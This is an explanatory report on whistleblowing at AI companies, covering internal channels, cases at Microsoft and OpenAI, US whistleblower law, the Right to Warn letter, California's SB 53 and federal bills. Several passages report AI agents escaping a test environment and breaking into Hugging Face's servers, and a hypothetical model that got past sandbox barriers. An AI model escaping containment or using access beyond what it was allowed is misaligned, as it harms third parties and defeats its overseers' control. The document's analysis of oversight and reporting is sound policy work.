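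Anthropic's arrangement has a different weakness, because the people who receive reports are not independent of the company's leadership. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who was Jared Kaplan when the policy appeared, is in charge of the safety policy that the reports are about. Kaplan co-founded the company, as did its president, who receives any report about him. Unlike a hotline operator, both can understand a technical complaint and have the power to act on it.

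*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve companies' published safety frameworks in December 2025 and found little independent oversight in them. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was 0%, though Anthropic scored 75%. Seven of the twelve scored 0% for involving internal auditors, who check whether a company follows its own rules. These scores measure written commitments, and a company may do more in practice.

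The promises in a whistleblowing policy may also be hard to enforce. Most American employees work "at will", so their employer can dismiss them for almost any reason the law doesn't forbid. AIWI warns that standard contract terms usually preserve this freedom whatever the policy promises. OpenAI's policy protects people who currently work for it from retaliation, but mentions former employees only in an appendix on the European Union. Anthropic and Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that they protect former employees too.

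#### Does reporting internally increase the risk?

The National Whistleblower Center, an American advocacy group, advises people to be very wary of internal channels. In support, AIWI cites a statistic that 95% of the retaliation cases the SEC documented involved people who had first reported internally.

That figure means little unless we know how many whistleblowers report internally first. Suppose that 950 of every 1,000 do, and that employers retaliate against 20% of all whistleblowers regardless of where they report. Of the 200 people who faced retaliation, 190, or 95%, would have reported internally, even though doing so added no risk. AIWI also reports that about 75% of people with successful SEC cases had gone to their employer first. If that were the share among all whistleblowers, 190 of the 200 retaliation cases would come from the 750 who reported internally and only 10 from the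 other 250. Internal reporters would then face about six times the risk, 25% against 4%.

Nobody knows which of these is closer to the truth, because people with successful cases may not be typical. There is reason to expect some difference, though, because an employer doesn't know who has spoken only to a regulator, in confidence, and so can't easily punish them.

### Shane Jones at Microsoft

Shane Jones was a software engineering manager at Microsoft who tested AI products in his spare time. In December 2023 he found what he thought was a way around the safeguards in DALL-E 3, an OpenAI image generator that Microsoft had built into Copilot Designer. He told Microsoft, which told him to report it to OpenAI. When he heard nothing back, he posted an open letter on LinkedIn asking OpenAI's board to withdraw the model. Microsoft's lawyers told him to delete the post, and he did.

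Jones wrote to members of Congress in January 2024. On 6 March he wrote to Microsoft's board and to Lina Khan, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency. He said the generator produced violent and sexualised pictures that nobody had asked for. The prompt "car accident" had given him a picture of a woman in her underwear kneeling in front of a car. He had asked Microsoft to withdraw the product until it had better safeguards, or at least to stop describing it as suitable for all ages, and the company had done neither.

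Microsoft replied that it had good internal channels and had recommended he use them so it could test his findings. OpenAI said his technique did not get around its safety systems. But within two days of CNBC's story about the March letters, Microsoft blocked several of the prompts he had complained about.

Jones had been reporting the problem internally for three months, so the timing strongly suggests that publicity prompted Microsoft to act. But the company only blocked a few words, which is quick and easy, whereas Jones had wanted it to take the product down. Microsoft may have considered his evidence properly and decided that the pictures were not bad enough for that. If so, the channel worked as intended, even though the company rejected his request.

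Jones used his own name and kept his job, so anonymity would not have helped him much. His difficulty was that Microsoft sold the product and OpenAI had made the model, and each could treat the problem as partly the other's. He needed someone with authority over the product to give him a decision and explain it. The section Microsoft added to its portal in 2025 at least provides a place to submit such a complaint. Microsoft also warns that it may discipline or dismiss anyone who retaliates.

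### The OpenAI board in November 2023

The board is the obvious place to take a complaint about a chief executive. In the autumn of 2023, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and himself a director, sent the company's three independent directors a 52-page memo in which he accused Sam Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. Sutskever testified in 2025, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that most of the screenshots in the memo came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. He sent the memo as a disappearing email because he worried that it would leak, and he kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions.

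These were two of the company's most powerful people, and one sat on the board. If Sutskever felt he needed to send his complaint in a disappearing email, a junior researcher could hardly have felt safe raising the same one.

OpenAI's directors learned some safety information only by chance. In 2022, Microsoft tested the unreleased GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India before OpenAI's internal safety board had approved it. According to a 2024 letter to Altman from Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan, Microsoft at first denied the test and admitted it only after a former OpenAI employee spoke out. The journalist Keach Hagey later reported that a director first heard of the test from an employee in passing, after a long board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it.

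The board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless he came back, including Sutskever, who said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Altman returned on 22 November, and Sutskever and two of the three directors who had received the memo left the board.

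People still disagree about how far this was a dispute about safety. Warren and Trahan wrote that the board acted partly on concerns about commercialising advances before understanding the consequences. The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for the new board, concluded in March 2024 that the cause was a breakdown of trust and not worries about product safety. OpenAI published only a summary of the firm's findings. The two explanations overlap, because directors who don't believe what a chief executive tells them can't oversee safety.

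The directors lost partly because they explained so little. Employees had been about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at roughly $86 billion, and the board had put that sale at risk for reasons it wouldn't give. Hagey reported that the directors felt unable to reveal how much of the evidence had come from Murati. If so, they lost the chance to persuade the staff because they were protecting a source. Any board that acts on a confidential complaint faces this problem, and it is worst when the complaint is about a popular leader whose departure would cost the staff money.

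### Security warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI staff had raised security concerns since before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, five people told Reuters (*OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say*, AsiaOne, 2026). Staff took these concerns to top executives and the board, but some came away thinking that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic.

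One complaint was that OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, where anyone with access could see the technical details of projects unrelated to their own work. Such a repository's size and disorder once gave some protection against thieves, but AI agents can now search it quickly. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, wrote that the leaders of AI companies "can't sacrifice velocity for security" because competition is so intense.

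OpenAI replied that it is one of the world's most targeted organisations and invests heavily in security. It said it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate stores with strict controls, and that the shared store does not contain its model weights. The five sources are anonymous, their conclusions about management's priorities are their own interpretation, and the company may have made improvements they never heard about. But their account is consistent with that of Leopold Aschenbrenner, who said he got a formal warning after sending the board a memo on security in 2023.

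In August 2026 an executive moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security work, one of the sources told Reuters. The company had disclosed the month before that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face's servers. The breach may have prompted the move after years of internal warnings had failed to, but the only evidence for that is the timing.

OpenAI's own technical report on the Hugging Face breach describes earlier warning signs. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, an internal team saw in late May that models under test were reaching the open internet, and a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June that did not stop the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some signs and failed to act on others. A better hotline would have helped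 little, because people inside OpenAI already had the information. The company needed a rule to stop the test after such a discovery until someone with authority had looked at it.

### Quieter barriers seen at AI companies

No representative survey of staff at the leading AI companies seems to have asked whether they trust these channels. AIWI, a whistleblower support group, says that many employees don't learn that a channel exists until it is too late, but the people who contact it are probably more worried than their colleagues. The evidence on what keeps staff quiet therefore comes from individual cases at AI companies and research on other workplaces.

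People often keep concerns to themselves even when no one has threatened them. When Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees in several industries for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), 85% could recall an important concern they had felt unable to raise with a boss. They mentioned fear of seeming a troublemaker or of damaging a relationship more often than fear of punishment. The signatures on *A Right to Warn* are a small piece of direct evidence from AI companies. All four current OpenAI employees who signed withheld their names, while most of the former employees gave theirs. The dismissals of October 2026 have probably made staff more cautious.

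Outside reviewers are temporary and have no say over promotions, so employees may tell them things they don't tell managers. *Third-party compliance reviews* cites research from other industries in which employees told reviewers about problems they had kept from senior management.

Staff may also know too little to complain. A former OpenAI employee told Obsolete that "details about safety procedures were very siloed", and that it was never clear what the company had promised or whether anyone had done it. Someone in that position may suspect that a colleague skipped a test but can't rule out that another team ran it. This is one person's experience. It could be consistent with the complaint that too many people could read OpenAI's code, since a company can open its code to all staff and still tell few of them about its safety decisions. OpenAI has since restricted access to sensitive work,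 which makes theft harder but also leaves fewer employees who might notice that something is wrong.

Loyalty to colleagues is harder to separate from self-interest. In *The Whistleblower's Dilemma and the Fairness–Loyalty Tradeoff* (2013), Adam Waytz, James Dungan and Liane Young found that people who had just written about the importance of fairness were more willing to report wrongdoing than people who had written about loyalty. The closest thing to evidence from an AI company is the letter that brought Altman back. Many of the 700 signers no doubt admired him or wanted to keep the company together, but they also had shares to sell, and Business Insider later reported that some had felt pressure to sign. An employee who agreed with the board would have had to leave her name off a letter that nearly all her colleagues had signed.

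### Barriers inferred from other workplaces

Many AI researchers in the United States are foreigners whose right to stay depends on their job. Someone on an H-1B, the usual visa for skilled workers, generally has up to 60 days after a job ends to find a new sponsor, change to another status or leave the country. She may also have to restart part of an application for permanent residence. A visa hasn't been the deciding factor in any well-known AI case, but people who kept quiet for this reason would be unlikely to say so. The 60-day limit also applies to people who resign, so leaving before speaking doesn't solve the problem. A researcher would need to find a new employer first, and might then hesitate to embarrass the old one.

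A researcher's chances of finding another employer may depend on people she has criticised. Only a few companies can give a safety researcher access to the most capable models, and their staff know one another from earlier jobs. A manager who doubts whether she can keep a confidence can warn another company in a short phone call that leaves no record. This is an inference from how small professions work. The experience of AI researchers so far is more encouraging, since rival companies have often hired safety staff who left OpenAI unhappy.

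Some people stay quiet because they think they can do more good by keeping their influence. James Thomson, a former White House official, called this the "effectiveness trap" in *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (1968). He had watched colleagues who doubted the war say nothing in one meeting so that people would listen to them in a later, more important one. The reasoning is often correct. If a safety researcher objects to every launch, her colleagues will soon stop inviting her to discuss them, and if she resigns, the company may replace her with someone who cares less. But the same reasoning applies at every later launch, so she may never object. She can guard against this by writing down in advance what would make her object openly, such as a launch before a particular test is finished, and showing the note to someone she trusts.

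## Why ordinary whistleblower law misses many AI warnings

In the United States, a researcher who objects openly usually has legal protection for her job only if her employer broke a law, but much of what worries safety researchers is legal.

William Saunders, who spent three years on OpenAI's technical staff, told the Senate in *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024) that there were long periods when he or hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed the access controls and stolen the company's most advanced models, including GPT-4. If he was right, a foreign government could have obtained the models by recruiting just one of them. But no general American law set a standard for how well an AI company must guard its models, so an engineer who took this to a government agency would have had no violation to report.

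### What the existing laws cover

A protected disclosure is a report that an employer cannot legally punish someone for making. Since most American staff work at will, a researcher needs a statute that protects her report. No single federal law covers all such reports at private companies, so she has to find a narrower one that applies to hers.

| Law | Whose staff it protects | What they can report | Whom they can tell |
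|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Public companies and some of their contractors | Certain frauds and breaches of SEC rules | Federal agencies, Congress, supervisors, internal investigators |
| Dodd-Frank Act | Public and private companies | Breaches of securities law | The SEC |
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | Employers in California | Breaches of any law or regulation | Government, supervisors, internal investigators |
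| New York Labor Law 740 | Employers in New York | Breaches of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Supervisors and public bodies |
| Whistleblower Protection Act | Federal agencies | Breaches of law, serious mismanagement, or a substantial and specific danger | Almost anyone, unless a statute or official secrecy forbids it |

#### Securities law

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after an accounting fraud destroyed the energy company Enron. OSHA, the federal agency that receives complaints under the Act, reproduces the text in *Sarbanes Oxley Act (SOX)*. An employee who wins a retaliation complaint can get her job back with back pay and interest, and she cannot sign these rights away by contract. But she has only 180 days to file. The Act covers staff at Google and Microsoft, but OpenAI and Anthropic were private companies in 2024, when the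 public argument about these laws began.

Employees cannot safely take their concerns to journalists. Boeing fired two auditors who had talked to a Seattle newspaper about the company's financial controls, and a federal appeals court ruled in *Tides v. Boeing* (2011) that Sarbanes-Oxley did not protect them.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 also covers private companies and offers double back pay, but SCOTUSblog's *Opinion analysis* explains that it defines a whistleblower as someone who gives information to the SEC. Paul Somers, a vice president at Digital Realty Trust, told senior managers about possible breaches of securities law, and the company fired him. First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Digital Realty Trust Inc v. Somers* notes that he had neither gone to the SEC nor filed a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint in time. He sued under Dodd-Frank, and in 2018 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that he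 didn't qualify as a whistleblower. Most companies ask staff to report internally first, as Somers did. Neither Act would protect a researcher who did the same at a private AI company, though a state law might help.

Both Acts can cover a safety problem if the company lied to investors about it. Suppose a company tells investors that it tests every model for biological risks and then skips the tests. A researcher who reports this is reporting a possible fraud. If the company had made no such claim, the model would be just as dangerous, but the researcher would have no fraud to report.

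Sarbanes-Oxley protects a researcher who reports suspected fraud and turns out to be wrong, as long as her belief was reasonable. Courts disagree about what counts as reasonable. *Reckoning Retaliation Objective Reasonableness SOX Whistleblower Cases* lists four federal appeals courts with the strictest test, including the Ninth Circuit, which covers California. There, the employee's theory has to come close to the legal elements of fraud, such as an intent to deceive, and few machine learning researchers could list those elements.

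Until 2011, the Labor Department's review board was even stricter, requiring a report to relate "definitively and specifically" to one of the listed laws. The department's *SOX Digest Protected Activity Definitively and Specifically Standard* traces that phrase to a 1998 case about nuclear safety.

#### California and New York

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code is probably the whistleblower law that matters most to staff at the leading AI companies, since so many of them work in the state. It covers breaches of any law, not just financial ones. It also applies when reporting problems is part of the employee's job, as it is for a safety researcher. The California Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that it applies even if the person she tells already knew about the breach.

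But the employee still has to point to a law. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of a company that releases a model without following its own safety policy, which may be clearly risky but legal. California's SB 53 has since narrowed this gap by requiring the largest developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. Even without SB 53, a company that advertises a safety policy and ignores it might be illegally deceiving its customers, but an employee would need a lawyer to tell her whether that argument was sound.

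Until New York changed its law in 2022, an employee had to show an actual violation that endangered the public. Now she needs only a reasonable belief in either a violation or a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". The law covers former employees too. An employee must try to tell her employer before going to a public body, except in cases such as imminent danger. An engineer in New York could have relied on this law to report the weakness Saunders described, though a court might have found the danger too indirect, since someone would have had to steal the model and then misuse it.

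*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) treats New York as the exception among the states. New Jersey comes fairly close, since its law protects employees who object to conduct that conflicts with a clear public policy on health or safety.

#### Government staff and contractors

New York borrowed the phrase "substantial and specific danger" from the law on federal employees, who have much more freedom to speak. In 2003 Robert MacLean, an air marshal, told a reporter that the government was about to take marshals off overnight flights to save money, shortly after officials had warned of a hijacking plot. The government later fired him for revealing sensitive security information. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that the Whistleblower Protection Act could protect him, because only an agency's regulations, not a statute, had forbidden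 the disclosure. That Act would not cover an engineer at a private AI company who told a reporter about a comparable danger.

A less familiar federal law extends the danger standard to people who work for government contractors. They can report to Congress, an inspector general or an internal investigator, among others. Bommasani and colleagues mention that government purchases of AI may bring some private staff under public-sector protections. Several AI companies sell to the government, so some of their researchers may have more protection than they realise. But it is unclear how closely the danger must relate to the government's contract, so someone worried about a consumer chatbot would be unwise to rely on this law.

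Sayidali and colleagues apply the various whistleblower laws to the Hugging Face breach. They think it is unclear whether any of these laws would have protected an employee who had foreseen the breach and told a government body. She would have been warning that a test might go wrong, and running a risky test is not generally illegal.

### The Right to Warn letter

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2024, called ordinary whistleblower protections inadequate "because they focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that worried its signers were not yet regulated.

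Eleven of the thirteen signers were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two came from Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four current OpenAI employees. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee to give his name. He said he had nothing to warn about at his own company and had signed partly to show that the letter was not just about OpenAI. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, three of the field's best-known scientists, endorsed the letter.

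The signers addressed their four demands to the companies, which could act without waiting for Congress.

| Demand | Barrier it addresses | Limit the signers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No agreements that ban criticism over risks, and no retaliation through vested equity | Exit contracts such as OpenAI's | Covers only risk-related criticism |
| A verifiably anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body | Fear of exposure, and reports that never leave the company | None stated |
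| A culture of open criticism, including criticism in public | Informal pressure and very broad confidentiality agreements | Companies may protect trade secrets and other intellectual property |
| No retaliation against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other processes fail | Companies that ignore a report, and laws that don't protect going public | Staff use an adequate anonymous process first, once one exists, and reveal no more than necessary |

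Jacob Hilton, one of the signers, said they made these requests because AI companies mostly reassure the public with voluntary commitments, and outsiders can't tell whether a company keeps them. If OpenAI gave a team too little time to finish the tests required by the company's own policy, the team might have nobody to tell except OpenAI.

thezvi quotes the companies' replies to the New York Times. In its reply, OpenAI said it was "proud of our track record" on safety and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial", but it accepted none of the demands. Google declined to comment. The whistleblowing policy OpenAI published that October partly met the second demand, but it did not set up the independent expert body the signers wanted.

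*The Open Letter*, a commentary from CASMI at Northwestern University, criticized the signers for writing about legal paperwork instead of warning people about bias, misinformation and loss of control. Readers did learn very little about what the signers had seen, but the signers could hardly have described it without breaking the confidentiality agreements they were objecting to.

### What former insiders told the Senate

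On 17 September 2024 a Senate subcommittee heard from four people who had left AI or social media companies. They were Saunders; Helen Toner, one of the OpenAI directors who had fired Sam Altman; Margaret Mitchell, formerly of Google; and David Evan Harris, formerly of Meta.

Saunders said he learned how exposed employees were when OpenAI asked him to sign its exit agreement. Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* records that he wanted protection for reports of a "suspected harm or risk imposed on society", even if no one suspected a crime. He also wanted the government to name a point of contact, because employees couldn't tell which officials could understand a technical problem or act on it.

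Mitchell had tried to teach herself where whistleblowing ended and breaking a confidentiality agreement began. She suggested an agency that employees could call with hypothetical questions. Without one, she said, "it's you and you alone" against a rich company's lawyers.

*Written testimony of Helen Toner* (Toner, 2024) describes companies where the launch date determines how much safety work the staff can do. This may be reckless, but it is not obviously illegal. Toner told the senators that potential whistleblowers would have to guess whether their concern was "enough of a financial issue" for the SEC to cover them. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, agreed that a company might break no law by failing to develop safety features, and that a strict reading of whistleblower law might then exclude an employee who reported the failure.

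Anyone can check the witnesses' legal point against the statutes, so it doesn't depend on how fairly they described their former employers. All of them no longer worked for the companies they criticised, and OpenAI would dispute some of what they said about it.

Toner added that the need for whistleblower protection "goes hand in hand with the lack of other rules". Lawrence Lessig, a law professor who represented Daniel Kokotajlo and ten other OpenAI employees without charge, made a similar argument. If legislators made more of the dangerous conduct illegal, California's existing law would protect people who reported it. An employee would find a clear rule much easier to use than a general standard of danger. But legislators can only write such rules for dangers they foresee, and Toner also told them that experts had not agreed on how to measure AI risks.

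### The argument for a right to warn

The case for protecting reports of lawful dangers has six premises:

1. Staff at AI companies sometimes learn of serious dangers that outsiders can't see.
2. Some of these dangers come from lawful conduct.
3. The law and their contracts leave staff who report such dangers open to punishment.
4. This keeps some of them quiet.
5. If they spoke, someone could reduce the danger.
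6. The good this did would outweigh the harm from mistaken or careless disclosures.

Saunders's account of OpenAI's security, if accurate, supports the first two. The third is largely true, except in New York, for some government contractors, and for dangers that a company has lied about to investors.

The six anonymous signatures are some evidence for the fourth premise, but fear of dismissal or a lawsuit is only part of what keeps people quiet. Beth Barnes, who left OpenAI and founded METR, wrote that she and many other researchers had felt unable to share their criticisms widely. She blamed confidentiality agreements, the companies' informal power and researchers' wish to be neutral experts. A company can make life harder for a critic's friends who still work there. It can also become less keen to collaborate with her, and a statute that overrides her contract can't change that.

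The fifth premise depends on who receives the warning. In 2024 no American agency had general authority to stop a company from launching a dangerous model, so an official who believed a report might have been able to do little except pass it on. Unless the recipient can act on a warning, whistleblower protection would mostly help people keep their jobs after giving it.

Most of the disagreement is about the sixth premise.

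#### Danger or disagreement?

A danger standard need not turn every lost argument about strategy into a protected disclosure, as a company might fear. The federal government has had such a standard for decades, and its courts have clarified how to apply it. Teresa Chambers, who ran the US Park Police, told the Washington Post in 2003 that she had too few officers to keep parks and parkways safe, and the government dismissed her. In her case, an appeals court said that judges should consider how likely, how soon and how severe the harm would be. She won her job back in 2011. In 2012, Congress specified that merely disagreeing with a lawful policy decision is not protected, unless the employee reasonably believes that the disclosure reveals a listed wrong or danger.

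A researcher who tells a regulator that her company is racing towards superhuman AI and ought to slow down would probably fail this test, because she names no particular harm and no date. Another might report that a model's safeguards failed in 30 of 100 attempts to get instructions for making a known pathogen, and that the launch is on Tuesday. She should pass, even if the instructions turn out not to work.

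The first researcher may be worried about the greater danger, and many of the best-known AI warnings resemble hers. A standard strict enough to exclude disputes about strategy will also exclude most of these warnings. This may be acceptable, because she can argue her case from public facts. She needs her employer to tolerate public criticism, which the letter's first and third demands were meant to secure.

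Reasonable belief is also harder to judge in AI than in accounting. A court would normally ask what someone with the employee's training could have believed. Toner wrote that experts "disagree wildly" about what to expect from AI, so a sincere specialist could find respectable support for almost any forecast. Courts would therefore have to rely mainly on the requirement that the danger be specific to separate warnings from opinions.

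#### Dangerous secrets

Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, told the signers on the day the letter appeared that they were making a serious error. He agreed that some form of whistleblower protection was needed. But he wrote that confidential information from a leading AI company "can be outright dangerous" if made public, and that the letter would give safety staff "carte blanche" to disclose it on their own judgement. He would have accepted a narrower request for freedom to discuss risks without revealing confidential material.

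He was right about the danger. Someone who publishes the exact prompt that defeats a model's safeguards helps everyone who wants to misuse the model. "Carte blanche" was an exaggeration, given the limits the signers accepted. But they didn't say who would decide whether a reporting process was adequate, so each employee would have decided that individually until the company had a process everybody accepted.

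Even thezvi, who sympathised with the signers, thought the fourth demand went too far. He preferred that someone facing an extreme danger break the rules and accept the consequences, though he thought companies should at least not sue or blacklist that person. Saunders and another signer, Daniel Ziegler, defended the demand as a way to make companies build a process that worked.

Achiam's narrower version wouldn't have solved the original problem, because staff still couldn't have shared the evidence for a claim about a particular model.

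A better answer is to vary what an employee may disclose according to the recipient, with the public last. Bommasani and colleagues think that companies can publish general information about risks without harming security, but that specific vulnerabilities should go first to the people who can fix them. The researcher with the pathogen test could give a regulator the prompts and the failure rate. If the regulator did nothing and the launch was about to go ahead, she could tell the public that the safeguards had failed a serious test, without explaining how to defeat them. Like an internal channel, this arrangement would need deadlines short enough to allow action before a launch.

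#### Will colleagues still invite safety staff?

Achiam also worried that product teams would exclude safety researchers. "Good luck getting product staff to add you to meetings", he wrote, if you announce that you may scuttle their launch or criticise it afterwards. Excluded researchers would notice fewer dangers, which would make a right to report them less useful.

Amanda Askell of Anthropic replied that colleagues who knew she could delay launches had still brought her into discussions about them, because they trusted her to be reasonable. This is encouraging but doesn't fully answer the objection, because a product manager may welcome someone who argues in a meeting and still avoid someone who might describe the meeting to a newspaper. Mitchell's testimony is a better reply. She told the senators that technology companies usually exclude their responsible-AI teams from critical decisions.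 If that is already normal, safety staff have less access to lose.

The objection is also weaker if the right belongs to all staff. A product team that excluded its safety researcher would still include engineers and managers who could report the same danger. Colleagues also have less to fear from a confidential report to a regulator than from a newspaper story, which is another reason for going to the public last.

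Achiam thought the letter endangered a valuable practice of open discussion at the leading companies. Staff there had long talked openly about AI catastrophe with their leaders' support, as long as they kept confidential information to themselves. thezvi doubted that confidentiality was the only limit. OpenAI staff who signed the exit agreement had also lost much of their freedom to speak when they left.

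## Laws and bills written for AI whistleblowers

Imagine a tester at a large AI company in California who is preparing a long cybersecurity test of an unreleased model. In a short trial, the model got past one of the two barriers around its test environment in 6 of 40 runs. She thinks that in a longer test it could get past both and reach the internet. No law forbids the test. She tells her manager about the risk on Monday, and he still orders her to start the test on Thursday.

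Most older whistleblower laws cover only breaches of law, so they wouldn't protect an AI researcher whose safety concern doesn't involve one. California now has a law written for researchers in that position, the European Union has extended its general whistleblower rules to AI, and members of the US Congress have proposed several bills. The researcher's position is different under each of them.

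### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Most of it concerns what AI companies must publish about safety, but it also adds a chapter on whistleblowers to the state's Labor Code. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. The law applies to "frontier developers", meaning companies that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations.

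It protects a "covered employee", which it defines as "an employee responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The tester fits this definition, but an engineer who notices the same weakness while repairing a server may not. A contractor who does the tester's job is generally not an employee.

A covered employee may report that the company has broken SB 53's rules, or report a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" that results from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve certain conduct by the model, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful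 human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

The threshold depends on how bad the incident could be, not on the average harm. A model that was certain to kill 40 people would fall below it. The law doesn't give a percentage for material risk, but if a court thought 1% was enough, a model with a 1% chance of killing 1,000 people, or 10 on average, could be above the threshold.

The tester's concern, that a model could evade its developer's control, is on the list, but she also needs reasonable cause to believe that the escape could do harm on this scale. When OpenAI's agents escaped from a test in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face's servers, nobody is known to have died. An employee who had predicted only that breach would probably not have met the threshold. Large property losses, such as a model stealing $2 billion without hurting anyone, may not be enough either, because the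 danger must still be to public health or safety.

She may have an easier route through her company's safety framework. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it, and the framework has to cover the risk of a model getting around oversight inside the company. If her company promises in its framework that both barriers will hold before any long test, the manager's order breaks the law, and she can report it without proving a catastrophic danger. If the company promises only "appropriate safeguards", she probably can't, so vaguer promises leave staff with less to report.

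#### Recipients, remedies and the anonymous channel

SB 53 protects reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or fix the problem. It doesn't protect reports to journalists. The company may not retaliate against someone who makes a protected report, and it may not adopt a contract or policy that prevents one. It also has to tell covered employees about these rights, either with a workplace notice or in writing every year.

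Under SB 53, an employee who suffers retaliation can sue, and she has to meet only the contributing-factor standard, as under California's general whistleblower law. If she wins, the court can order the company to pay her legal fees. SB 53 doesn't entitle her to a multiple of her lost pay, but she can still seek other remedies under California law.

She can also ask for a temporary court order while the case continues, and the judge must consider how the company's conduct might scare her colleagues out of speaking up. An appeal doesn't suspend the order. Trevor Murray's case against UBS was still unresolved 13 years after the bank fired him, so an early order could help a researcher more than a large award at the end.

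The large developers must also run an internal channel that accepts anonymous reports. Employees need only believe in good faith that there is a danger or a violation, which is an easier standard to meet than reasonable cause. The company must give the reporting employee monthly updates on its investigation and its response. This requirement is stricter than OpenAI's own policy on safety concerns, which promises notice only when a review ends. Officers and directors must see the reports at least quarterly, except any that accuse them.

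#### The late amendments

Earlier versions of the bill covered contractors and unpaid advisers. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported criticism that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards. The criticism seems largely right about eligibility, but "illusion" is too strong, because the law does cover the people whose job is to look for dangerous test results, and they are often the most likely to see them.

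SB 53 also leaves California's general whistleblower law in place for everyone else. That law still protects an engineer outside the safety team who reports that the company broke its published framework, but neither law protects her if she reports a danger that breaks no law.

The attorney general must publish an annual summary of covered employees' reports, starting in 2027. It will be anonymous and aggregated, but it may show whether anyone is using the law.

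Federal law could also override SB 53. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026) describes a December 2025 executive order in which President Trump aimed to stop states from regulating AI. A president can't repeal a state law by order, but Congress can override one by passing a law.

### The federal bills

Republican senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792) in the U.S. Senate in May 2025 with five colleagues from both parties. The bill would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their role. It would also apply beyond frontier AI companies. For example, an insurer that uses AI to decide claims could be an employer under the bill.

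These people could report:

- a violation of federal law connected with the development or use of AI
- a security lapse that could let someone steal a state-of-the-art AI system
- a failure to "appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI poses to public safety, public health or national security

William Saunders warned that hundreds of OpenAI engineers could have stolen GPT-4. The clause on security lapses would cover that warning, and he wouldn't have had to identify a law that the company had broken.

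The bill protects reports to regulators, law enforcement, any member of Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague with authority to deal with the problem. The person can be wrong, as long as the belief was reasonable. Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* describes the standard as good faith, but the bill's wording is stricter. Blake Lemoine was sincere when he reported that Google's chatbot was sentient, but he would probably have failed a test of reasonable belief.

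The employer may not dismiss, demote, suspend, threaten, blacklist or harass someone for a protected report. This protection continues after the job ends. An employee who wins gets her job back with the same seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs. She can't sign these rights away, and the company can't force her into private arbitration.

Under the bill, a researcher would first complain to the Department of Labor, and could sue in federal court and ask for a jury trial if the department hadn't decided within 180 days. LegisLetter's *S. 1792* gives the filing deadline as generally six years, but that may be wrong for the complaint to the department. The bill handles those complaints through a procedure borrowed from aviation law, which normally allows only 90 days. The six years apply to the lawsuit, which she can't bring until she has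 complained to the department, so she could lose her claim by relying on the longer period.

#### Failing to respond appropriately

The phrase "failure to appropriately respond" may weaken the bill's protection for employees. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an analysis by two groups that support the bill, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) argue that no other federal whistleblower law contains the phrase. They fear that an employee would have to show both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate, and that a company could cite any response, however superficial, as a defence. They want Congress to delete the phrase.

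They probably overstate the burden, because the employee needs only a reasonable belief that the company failed to respond. But the phrase creates another problem, as the tester's case shows. When she first warns her manager on Monday, the company has arguably not yet failed to respond, because nobody has had a chance to. If he fired her on the spot, the company could argue that the bill didn't cover her warning. By Tuesday he has ordered the test despite her warning, which she can report. Deleting the phrase would protect her from the start.

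#### The defence bill and the Great American AI Act

By June 2026 the Senate had only sent S. 1792 to a committee, according to LegisLetter. Only one of the committee's 23 members had signed on to the bill. BSA, a trade group for software companies, was the only organisation listed as lobbying on it, although such listings don't show whether a group supports or opposes a bill.

That month Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons tried a faster route by proposing nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Congress regards that bill as essential, so legislators often attach unrelated measures to it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), for example, includes a forestry act and a water resources act. Sayidali and colleagues credit the amendment with extending protection to contractors,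 but S. 1792 already covered them.

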